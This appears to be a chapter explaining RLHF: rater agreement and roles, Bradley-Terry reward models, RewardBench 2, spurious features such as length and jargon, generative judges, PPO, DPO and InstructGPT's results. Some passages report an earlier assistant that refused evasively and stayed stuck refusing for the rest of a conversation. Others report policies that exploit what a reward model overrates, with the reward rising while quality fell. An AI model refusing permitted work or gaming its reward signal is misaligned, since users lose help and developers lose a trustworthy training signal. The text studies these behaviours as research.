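The usual way to check raters is to see how often they agree. Raters choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time.

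| Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT's screened raters, with each other | 72.6% |
| A second group hired by OpenAI without screening, with each other | 77.3% |
| Anthropic's raters, with Anthropic's researchers | about 63% |

Raters who never took OpenAI's screening test agreed with each other more than those who did, which casts a little doubt on the test's value. The Anthropic figure comes from about 320 comparisons and measures raters' agreement with the researchers rather than with each other, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's raters were more careless. When Stiennon and colleagues' researchers compared summaries for their own project, they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

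An agreement rate also can't distinguish careless raters from raters who want different things. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, and each rater finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 72.6% then gives a p of about 0.84. On this reading, raters make a mistake roughly one time in six, and a developer should train them better or collect more votes. Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes, but 84% of people like warm replies, 16% like brisk ones, and every comparison is between a warm reply and a brisk one. The agreement rate would be the same, but more training or more votes would only help the developer overrule the 16% with greater confidence.

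To tell these cases apart, the developer has to have several people judge the same comparison and check whether the same people keep agreeing with each other. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor judge most comparisons, which they acknowledge hides disagreement.

Another check uses gold labels, which are the researchers' own careful judgments of a small set of comparisons. The researchers mix these comparisons into everyone's work and see who gives the same answers. Bai and colleagues found this hard to do with open-ended conversations, because each rater talks about something different. They also tried having raters review each other's conversations, but people who raised difficult subjects got lower agreement scores, because it is harder to choose between two replies to a difficult question. Dismissing the lowest scorers would have removed some of the people the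 researchers most wanted to keep.

### Three jobs a rater can have

Whether disagreement among raters is a fault depends on why the developer is asking them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles raters can have and argues that developers rarely say which one they intend.

- Extension: raters stand in for the designers, who haven't time to judge every answer. If a designer thinks that a rater got one wrong, he can simply overrule her.
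- Evidence: raters tell the designers something they don't already know. This can be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or it can be what a community thinks, such as whether people there would find a joke offensive.
- Authority: raters decide on behalf of a wider public, like a small legislature. Their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think it mistaken. Coyne argues that raters can have this standing only if they are a random or representative sample, and probably only if the developer has agreed to be bound by them.

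The roles call for different pipelines:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check | How to pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Gold labels, agreement between raters | Binary |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between raters | Usually binary |
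| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Scalar |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Open: needs a moral argument |

Binary pooling turns several raters' judgements into one verdict, usually the majority's, while scalar pooling keeps the proportion. If seven out of ten raters find a joke in a condolence letter tasteless, binary pooling records "tasteless" and scalar pooling records 0.7.

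When raters are judging a matter of fact, the majority is often right. If nine raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, which Coyne cites to defend binary pooling for facts. The theorem doesn't apply to the joke, because the three people who laughed didn't make an error. If the developer wants to know what the community thinks, the answer is the seven-to-three split. For authority, majority rule is a familiar default, but Coyne leaves the choice open because it depends on what is fair to the people who lose the vote.

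Coyne counts InstructGPT as a case of extension. Ouyang and colleagues say they were aligning the model to their raters' preferences and to their own, since they wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions. Coyne counts Bai and colleagues' pipeline as a case of evidence, because they hoped the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking.

### Why screening for agreement defeats representation

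A company might reasonably want raters who agree with its designers and also raters who represent the public. Coyne argues that the same people can't do both.

Suppose a developer draws 100 applicants at random to judge condolence letters. Forty of them like letters that say the dead man is with God now, and 60 would rather not read this. The researchers, who share the majority's taste, prepare a test of 100 pairs of letters. In 30 of the pairs, the only real difference is the religious consolation. Applicants who like it can score at most 70%, even if they agree with the researchers on every other pair, so a cutoff of 75% excludes all 40 of them.

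The developer's original sample was perfectly representative, but the screening cut support for religious consolation from 40% to zero. A reward model trained on the remaining raters' judgements will score it lower for everyone, including religious widows. Agreement between raters on those 30 pairs rose from about 52% to 100%, so the data has improved by the usual measure. A better pooling rule can't fix this later, because there are no dissenting judgements left to pool.

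Screening makes sense if the raters' job is to extend the company's own judgment, and OpenAI did not present its contractors as representatives of anyone. It becomes a problem when a company screens its raters this way and then describes their choices as the public's. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that it can make the raters look responsible for harms even though the company kept control.

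Coyne also finds smaller inconsistencies in both 2022 pipelines. For example, OpenAI asked applicants which cultural groups' sensitivities they could recognise, which sounds more like a search for people who can provide evidence than for people who would copy the designers. This criticism seems too strict, because Coyne allows that designers may simply want raters to track what a community thinks, and OpenAI's researchers said they wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups.

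The complaint about vague instructions is more convincing. A rater asked to check whether an answer is "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may wonder whether to apply the company's policy, her own view or her neighbours' views. If raters choose differently, the reward model learns from a mixture of all three. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters agree so little, though nobody seems to have tested it by giving the same comparisons to raters with clearly different roles.

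Coyne advises splitting the judging up by quality and choosing the raters' role for each one. Designers can reasonably decide whether their assistant sounds excited or neutral, so raters can apply the designers' judgement on tone. People with medical knowledge should check doses. Coyne thinks representatives of the public should decide whether an assistant takes a stance on who won the 2020 US election or declines to answer, even though there is a fact about who won. Separate pipelines cost more, and someone still has to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict.

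### When a model does the judging

Human raters are slow and expensive, and a developer who changes their instructions has to collect the judgements again. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) therefore had a language model do part of the judging. They kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used AI feedback for harmlessness, based on a list of about ten written principles that they called a constitution.

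The method has two stages. In the first, an assistant trained only to be helpful answers prompts that invite bad behaviour. One prompt is a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then have the assistant criticise its answer against a principle and rewrite it. In the rewritten answer, the assistant explains that hacking the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy. The researchers repeat this several times, drawing a principle at random each time, and then train a model to imitate the final versions.

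In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each prompt, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle. The researchers train a reward model on these picks and on human comparisons for helpfulness, then use it to train the assistant in the usual way. Raters preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that had learned harmlessness from human comparisons.

One reason for the change was that Anthropic's raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, which sometimes left the earlier assistant stuck refusing for the rest of a conversation. The researchers wanted an assistant that would explain its objections. They also told the raters who tested the new assistant to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so some of its advantage comes from test instructions that favoured the behaviour it was trained to show.

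AI feedback still carries somebody's values, which now enter through both the written principles and the model that applies them. The researchers say they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way. Whoever writes such a list, whether a few employees or, as in a later project, members of the public, decides what it mentions and leaves out. A principle may require the model to avoid harmful answers without settling whether a blunt joke about a dead man's driving is harmful. The model applies the word based on its training, which draws on text by millions of people and, in many cases, on the judgements of earlier raters. Coyne describes the result as a mixture in which the principles extend the designers' judgement and the model supplies something like evidence about what the words mean.

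Written principles have the advantage that people can read them, whereas nobody can look through tens of thousands of private comparisons and say what overall standard they imply. Outsiders can quote one of the published rules that OpenAI takes into account in training and object to it. They will find it much harder to learn how the judging model applies the rule to a particular answer, or how much weight the rule has against a signal such as users' approval.

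A developer can reasonably use a model as a rater when the developer can put the standard into words and the model applies it as careful people would. The developer can test this by having people judge a few hundred of the same comparisons and reading the cases where the model disagrees with them. For a condolence letter, a model can probably judge whether the letter mentions something particular about the dead man. People who have lost someone should judge whether it would comfort his widow, at least until a developer has shown that the model predicts their answers. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown.

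### One request and two sets of instructions

Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when judging training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final tests. In those tests, raters could still prefer a more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the stakes were high, as with loan applications.

A user might write, "Write the paragraph about my income for a loan application. I make about $2,000 a month at the café, but put $3,000 so they approve it."

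Answer A is a polished paragraph that gives his income as $3,000. Answer B is equally polished but gives his income as $2,000. It also includes a note explaining that a false figure could get him into trouble and suggesting that he add any tips or other earnings.

A rater who follows the training instructions should pick A, because it does what the user asked and B doesn't. If she follows the instructions for the final tests, she should pick B because A is false and could leave the user with a debt he can't repay, even if her own view of lying to a bank hasn't changed.

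The researchers openly acknowledged that the priorities in training differed from those in the final tests. They had raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests because that was what they really cared about. Doing the same in training would have required deciding when the model should refuse a user's request, which they left for later work. The reward model therefore learned from comparisons in which raters put helpfulness first.

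## Turning comparisons into a reward model

When a rater picks one of the two loan paragraphs, developers record the request, the paragraph she chose and the one she rejected. They then fit the reward model to many thousands of these records.

### Replacing the last layer

As a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Its last layer turns that list into a probability for every possible next token. A reward model replaces that layer with a much smaller one, which multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results to produce the score.

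The rest of the network stays, so the reward model also starts with some of the language model's tendencies. Training then adjusts the old layers along with the new one. Ouyang and colleagues started from a version of GPT-3 trained to imitate example answers written by raters. Their largest policy had 175 billion parameters, but they used reward models with 6 billion because this saved computation and because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

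### The Bradley-Terry model

The training data contains choices but no scores, so developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is also the basis of chess ratings. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

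Training needs a measure of how badly the model did on each comparison, called the loss. Here it is

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The loss is close to zero when the model gave the rater's choice a high probability and large when it gave that choice a low one. The table also shows the slope, which is how fast the loss falls as the gap widens. The slope always equals 1 minus the probability of the rater's choice.

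| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability of the rater's choice | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

Each update pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, in proportion to the slope of the loss. A comparison that the model already gets right by 2 points produces less than a quarter of the push of one where both answers score equally. The strongest pushes come from comparisons that the model gets wrong, which is sensible unless the rater was wrong. The formula treats a misclick the same way as a subtle judgement.

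If a rater ranks nine answers, each answer appears in eight of the resulting comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it did well on the training data and worse on anything new. They solved this by putting all the comparisons from one prompt into the same update, which also took much less computation because the model had to process each answer only once.

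### A prediction that can fail

Suppose a hundred people compare replies to the man panicking about his presentation. Reply A offers sympathy and a plan for the evening, reply B offers only the plan, and reply C offers only the sympathy.

If 73 of the 100 prefer A to B, the gap that fits is log(73 ÷ 27), or 0.99. If 60 prefer B to C, the gap is log(60 ÷ 40), or 0.41. Gaps add up, so A should score 1.40 more than C, which the formula turns into a probability of 0.80. The model therefore predicts that about 80 people in 100 would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them.

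This lets a reward model rank answers that were never compared directly, but it relies on a testable assumption that one score per answer can explain people's choices. Replies A and C differ only in the plan. Perhaps a third of people, late at night and already frightened, would rather not have a plan, and only 65 choose A over C. No three scores can then reproduce all the results. The scores with the lowest total loss predict 67, 54 and 71 instead of 73, 60 and 65, so each prediction is off by about six people. The problem is worse if most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because any set of scores will then get at least one majority wrong.

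### What a score does not mean

The formula uses only differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Adding 5 to the score of every reply to the presenter doesn't change the predictions or the loss. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the example answers their raters wrote averaged 0. Without a convention like this, a score of 1.4 doesn't mean that a reply is good, or even acceptable.

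Gaps are also easy to misread. If 52 people in 100 prefer one reply to another, the gap is 0.08. A gap this small could mean that all 100 people barely noticed a difference, or that 52 badly want sympathy and 48 find it patronising. A large gap means that nearly everyone agreed, but they may have agreed about something trivial. For example, if 95 people in 100 prefer the version of a letter without a typing error, the gap is 2.94.

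### Accuracy and its ceiling

The simplest way to check a reward model is to hold back some comparisons from training and count how often the model scores the chosen answer higher. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices of raters in the held-out group, and 72.4% of the choices of raters in the training groups. So most of what the models learned carried over to other people, at least to those OpenAI had hired in the same way.

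An accuracy of 72.4% sounds mediocre, but the raters themselves agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. It is tempting to conclude that the model was about as good as it could be. That depends on how the disagreement was spread:

- Suppose every comparison splits raters 84 to 16. Two raters then agree about 73% of the time, but a model that always predicts the majority's choice is right 84% of the time.
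- Suppose raters are unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest. They again agree about 73% of the time, but now no model can do better than 73%.

The reward model was therefore either almost perfect or up to 11 points short, and the agreement rate alone can't show which.

### RewardBench 2 and its successors

Held-out accuracy measures only how often a reward model agrees with its own raters, so researchers use shared test sets to compare reward models with each other. *RewardBench* (2024), an early one, paired a better and a worse answer to each prompt, covering chat, reasoning and safety. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them real users' requests that had not appeared in earlier tests. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one good answer above all three bad ones, so guessing earns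 25%.

The test has six parts: factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), maths, safety, staying on topic, and ties. The ties part uses questions with several right answers, like "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without a strong preference for "red" over "green". The gap in score between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones.

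Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower than on the first version. The best in the 2025 paper, a model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models and found that the usual advice to make only one pass through the data was too cautious, since eight of their eighteen best models were trained on two passes.

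The benchmark favours questions with defensible right answers because people's preferences are subjective. This makes the scoring less ambiguous, but it also makes a high score weak evidence that a reward model can tell whether a letter is comforting.

RewardBench 2 was still in use in June 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested judging models on five of its six parts, leaving out ties because those judges had to pick a single best answer. Newer tests cover some of what RewardBench 2 lacks. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), describes Long-form RewardBench, which uses document-length answers and examines whether an error's position in the text matters. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) pairs answers of similar overall quality and checks whether the reward model can pick the one that suits a particular user.

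### Does a better score give a better policy?

A developer mostly wants to know which reward model will train the best assistant. Malik and colleagues tested this in two ways.

In the first test, a language model wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. This method, called best-of-N sampling, involves no further training. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score and the quality of the picked answers had a correlation of 0.87, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rise together perfectly.

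In the second, they trained a policy with reinforcement learning against each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged about 60, provided they suited the policy. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped; they came from a different line of models than the policy or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a top reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the top reward model itself.

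Other results are similar. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training. In *Personalized RewardBench*, the correlation between a reward model's rank on the benchmark and its rank when used for training was only 0.37, though this was better than the two alternatives tested. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy "poorly understood".

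Part of the explanation may be that accuracy counts every mistake as equally bad. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified form of training mathematically and found that some mistakes are harmless and others help. For example, a wrong score for an answer hardly matters if the policy almost never writes that answer.

Suppose a policy writes a form letter to the widow 59% of the time, a warm but generic letter 40% of the time, and the letter about the roses 1% of the time. Their true qualities are 0, 0.5 and 1, which gives an average of 0.21. In the simplest case that Shang and colleagues study, the push on each letter is its probability times the amount by which its score beats the average:

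- With correct scores, the push on the generic letter is 0.40 × 0.29, or about 0.116. The push on the letter about the roses is 0.01 × 0.79, or about 0.008. Training mostly teaches the policy to write generic letters, and it can stay stuck there for a long time.
- If the reward model wrongly gives the generic letter 0, the average drops to 0.01. The push on the generic letter is now slightly negative, and the push on the letter about the roses is about 0.010, the only positive one.

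This reward model would lose points on a benchmark for failing to tell a warm letter from a form. Shang and colleagues designed versions of accuracy that weight mistakes by the harm they do in training. These usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly. No benchmark score can yet replace training a trial policy and having people read what it writes.

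### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

Raters' choices don't come with reasons, so a reward model can learn to reward anything that tends to accompany the answers they choose. If thorough answers are usually long, a model that rewards length will predict many choices correctly, but it will also overrate long answers that aren't thorough.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured this by changing one feature of an answer at a time. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions, for instance to add jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so both carried any other traces of GPT-4o's editing. Four reward models scored each pair, and three people judged it by majority vote. For vagueness, which was tested on questions about language research,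 the judges were the researchers themselves.

The reward models preferred the padded version of an answer 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models also chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time, and on both jargon and vagueness they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. They chose answers with lists or similar structure 89.5% of the time, but people liked these almost as much, so it would be unfair to call that a mistake. (On a fifth feature, sycophancy, the reward models favoured the more agreeable answer about as often as people did.)

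The researchers then looked for the cause in 2,500 comparisons from the data that all four reward models had trained on. Raters chose the answer with lists 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had them, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. The imbalance for jargon is small, and it may well exist because experts use technical terms in good answers. But a reward model that learns to slightly favor jargon will also favor it in answers where it adds nothing.

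The researchers corrected this by adding comparisons in which the answer with the feature loses. They took pairs where neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the chosen answer as the winner. Between 500 and 1,000 such examples per feature were enough to change the reward models' behaviour noticeably. When they combined the examples for three features, the preference for padded answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, for jargon from 47.5% to just over 23%, and for vagueness from about 61% to 38.5%.

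Agreement with people improved less evenly. In the single-feature experiments, disagreement fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. For length it fell by only 3.4 points, well within the margin of error. For structure it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, also within the margin of error. Even so, the researchers think the structure correction went too far, because the reward models' preference for lists had already been close to people's. It would be wise to measure what people want before removing a supposed bias.

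The corrected models scored almost the same on the first RewardBench as before, which suggests that the correction had few side effects. But a developer who looked only at that benchmark would not have noticed the problem or the correction.

### Target features and spoiler features

The rewriting method tests features that somebody already suspects. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range. It distinguishes target features, which the developer wants the reward model to learn, from spoiler features, which the model learns by accident. The study used Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 comparisons, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the targets and 17 possible spoilers, such as eloquence and a positive tone.

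GPT-4 Turbo marked which features each conversation had. The researchers then used regression to estimate how many points a feature adds to the score when the other features stay the same. They call this the feature's imprint. They measured imprints for two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one before training on Anthropic's comparisons and one after.

| Feature | Imprint before | Imprint after |
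|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 |

Scores after training ranged from −8.5 to 6.2, so 2.09 points is a lot. Training did what the developers presumably hoped, though fluency still raised an answer's score.

The trained model also scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the comparisons, even though it had trained on this dataset. The earlier model had ranked nearly a third of these correctly, or 8% of all the comparisons. Revel and colleagues call this resistance to alignment, a term that probably overstates the problem. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of all pairs. Where the reward model disagreed with the raters both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where the reward model had agreed with them both times. Many of the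 reward model's apparent errors may therefore be comparisons where the two answers were about equally good, or where the rater chose the wrong one.

In a last test, another language model reworded 1% of the comparisons while keeping their meaning. The reward model ranked 74% of these correctly before the rewording and 71% after. Of the features the researchers tracked, only tone had a statistically significant effect. When the chosen answer became less positive in tone, the odds of a wrong ranking rose by about 13%.

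Revel and colleagues suggest that developers publish feature labels along with their comparisons, and balance the data so that spoilers don't accompany the targets. Developers could also state in advance what imprint each feature should have, then check whether training produced it. This seems useful, but the reward models had only 435 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and different language models sometimes gave different labels. Someone also has to decide what counts as a spoiler, which can depend on the question. A positive tone is a distraction in an answer about drug doses but may be an important part of a reply to a frightened man.

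### Reward models that write a judgement first

An ordinary reward model produces a score without an explanation. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment of the answers before giving its verdict. It can reason about the answers as it writes, and developers can read the assessment.

The extra room helps most where an answer needs checking. Malik and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model prompted to act as a judge, scored 89.8% on the maths part of RewardBench 2, while the best ordinary reward model scored 77.6%. On staying on topic, the ordinary model scored 98.4% and Gemini 80.5%. Writing also takes far more computation than producing one number, and training may need millions of judgements. If the judge only picks between two answers, the developer still has to turn its choices into a graded score, for example by counting how many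 other answers in the group each one beats.

A written judgement can also show that a reward model reached the right verdict for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about someone who froze during a presentation. One reply is kind and lists advice, while the other explains the role of the amygdala and tells the person to practise more. The reward model rightly picks the kind reply, but its stated reason is that bullet points are easy to scan. A policy trained against this reward model may learn to use bullet points when replying to someone who is upset.

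To see how common this is, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each comparison in three benchmarks, then check whether the reward model's explanation captured the same main reasons. Two generative reward models were almost equally accurate on a version of RewardBench 2, at 87.9% and 88.5%. But on another benchmark, HelpSteer3, the first gave a poor reason for 40% of its correct verdicts and the second for 59%. When the researchers trained the same policy against each model, the reward rose steadily both times, but the policy's actual performance kept improving with the first and collapsed with the second.

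Across all the reward models the researchers used for training, accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's later performance, while the share of verdicts that were right for the right reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, several of which the researchers trained themselves. On HelpSteer3, the models' accuracies also lay within about three points of each other, so differences in accuracy could predict little.

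The proposed correction changes how the judge is trained. The usual method rewards it for every correct verdict. For a judge with 14 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with poor reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. Lai and colleagues instead rewarded the judge only when the verdict was correct and a second model accepted the reason. Accuracy rose to 76.3%, and the share with poor reasons fell to 29.2%. A policy trained against this judge averaged 61.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for the usual method and 53.9 before training. Most of the gain came from general chat. With a smaller judge, the new method also gave the best average, but the policy's score for following precise instructions fell from 32.0 to 26.9.

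The method is only as good as the reference reasons, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of them after being told the correct choice. That works well when one answer contains a calculation error. With two decent condolence letters, there may be several good reasons to prefer the same one, and Gemini's explanation may leave out the rater's own. A judge's written reason also doesn't prove what produced its verdict. The judge could learn to write about empathy while bullet points still affect its choice, so it is worth testing whether adding or removing them changes the verdict.

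## Training the language model against the score

Developers train the policy to get higher scores from the reward model. They also want it to stay fairly close to the reference model, because the reward model's scores are most reliable for the sort of answers that raters compared.

### One training step

Training repeats the same step thousands of times. For the man who is panicking about his presentation, it works like this:

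1. The policy writes a reply, and the reward model gives it a score, say 2.0.
2. The algorithm subtracts a charge for distance from the reference model. The charge is β × log(policy's probability of the reply ÷ reference model's probability of it), where β (beta) is a number the developer sets. If the policy is now twice as likely as the reference model to write this reply and β is 0.1, the charge is 0.1 × 0.69, or about 0.07. That leaves 1.93.
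3. The algorithm compares the result with the reward it expected for this prompt. If it expected 1.2, the reply beat expectation by 0.73.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy to make the reply more likely. If the reply had fallen short of expectation, the adjustment would have made it less likely.

The third step is needed because scores have no natural zero, so a reply that scores 5 is poor if most replies to the prompt score about 6.

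### The objective and its exact solution

Over many prompts, these steps push the policy towards the highest value of

objective = average reward − β × KL

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log(policy's probability ÷ reference model's probability) over the answers the policy writes. It is measured in nats and is 0 when the two models are identical. The deduction in the second step is therefore the KL penalty for a single answer.

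Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the exact solution, which earlier researchers had already derived:

final probability = reference probability × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model writes only three replies to the presenter:

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Final probability, β = 1 | Final probability, β = 0.25 |
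|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You'll be fine" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| A plan for the evening | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.027 |
| Sympathy and a plan | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.972 |

For β = 1, multiplying the three reference probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39 gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing each result by their total, 2.79, gives the final probabilities.

With β = 1, the average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35 and the policy moves 0.32 nats from its starting point, so the objective is 1.03. A policy that always wrote the third reply would receive a reward of 2 but a penalty of 1.61. Its objective of 0.39 would be worse than the starting policy's 0.70. With β = 0.25, the penalty for the same distance is a quarter as large, and the best policy writes the third reply about 97% of the time.

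Under this formula, training shifts the odds between two answers according to the gap between their rewards divided by β, so a small enough β can turn a narrow majority among raters into a near-certain answer. An answer that the reference model would write once in a billion attempts needs a reward about 21 × β higher than a common answer's to become as likely, so this kind of training mostly reweights things the model could already write.

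Nobody can compute the solution directly for a real language model, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Developers therefore use algorithms that approximate the solution.

### PPO and group-based methods

Most of the early work, including InstructGPT, used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains another network, the value model, to predict how much reward the policy will get on a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues started their value model as a copy of the reward model.

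PPO also limits how much the policy can change at once. It typically reuses a batch of answers for several small updates. Once an update has made a token about 20% more likely than when the policy generated it, PPO removes the incentive to make it even more likely on that batch. This keeps training stable, but it doesn't keep the policy near the reference model. A 20% rise repeated over ten batches makes a token about six times as likely, so developers also add the KL penalty.

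Group-based methods such as GRPO drop the value model and instead use the average reward across a group of answers to the same prompt as the expected reward. This saves the memory and computation of training another large network, but requires generating more answers per prompt.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection samples n answers from the reference model and shows the user the highest-scoring one, without training the policy. With the three replies above and n = 4, the user sees the sympathetic plan whenever it is sampled at least once, which happens 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the time. That is close to the result of training with β = 1.

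The distance from the reference model has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1) ÷ n

This gives 1.8 nats for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Best-of-n therefore stays close to the reference model, but every request requires generating n answers, so it suits experiments better than an assistant that handles many requests.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution also works backwards. If a policy is the best one for some reward, then

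reward = β × log(policy's probability ÷ reference model's probability) + β × log Z

In the example with β = 1, the log ratio is log(0.529 ÷ 0.2) = 0.97 for the sympathetic plan and log(0.179 ÷ 0.5) = −1.03 for "You'll be fine". The difference of 2.00 equals the difference between the two replies' rewards, because Z is the same for both and cancels.

The Bradley-Terry model predicts which of two responses a rater will prefer using only the difference between their scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces a reward model's scores with log ratios, which compare the probability the policy gives a response with the probability the reference model gives it. It then trains the policy to predict the raters' choices, using the same loss as for a reward model. Comparisons that these implicit rewards rank wrongly have the largest effect on the policy, and Rafailov and colleagues found that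 a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

DPO also needs no value model and no new answers during training. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of a text and matched or beat it at summaries and single-turn dialogue. But this basic form of DPO learns only from a fixed set of comparisons. If the policy starts giving odd answers partway through training, no new comparisons are added to correct them.

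The raters' values are still stored in the policy's own probabilities. Any two language models define an implicit reward through the log ratio of their probabilities, which is the reward that would turn the first model into the second. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) applies this to two unrelated models. The paper adjusts the formula because the raw ratio can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would write.

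### What InstructGPT gained and lost

InstructGPT was the first detailed evidence that this kind of training works across a wide range of requests. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. Part of this preference arose because GPT-3's prompt didn't indicate that it should follow instructions. When Ouyang and colleagues added examples of good behaviour to the prompt, the figure fell to 71%. Raters also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

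Some of the gains were in accuracy. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3. It did no better without that request, and was much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic. These results fit its training, in which raters put helpfulness to the user first.

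Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

However, the first version scored lower than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which tests common sense about how a passage continues, and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called such a loss an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would avoid a method if the loss was large.

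Increasing the KL penalty lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP. One likely reason is that the penalty measures distance only on answers to customers' requests, and captures little of what happens to abilities those requests don't exercise. The researchers had more success adding a third term to the objective, which rewards the policy for predicting text from the original pretraining data. This reduced the drop in scores on every test and put InstructGPT ahead of GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it still trailed on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raters liked the model's answers about as much as before.

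### Over-optimisation

A policy trained for long enough will learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates. Its score then keeps rising while its answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

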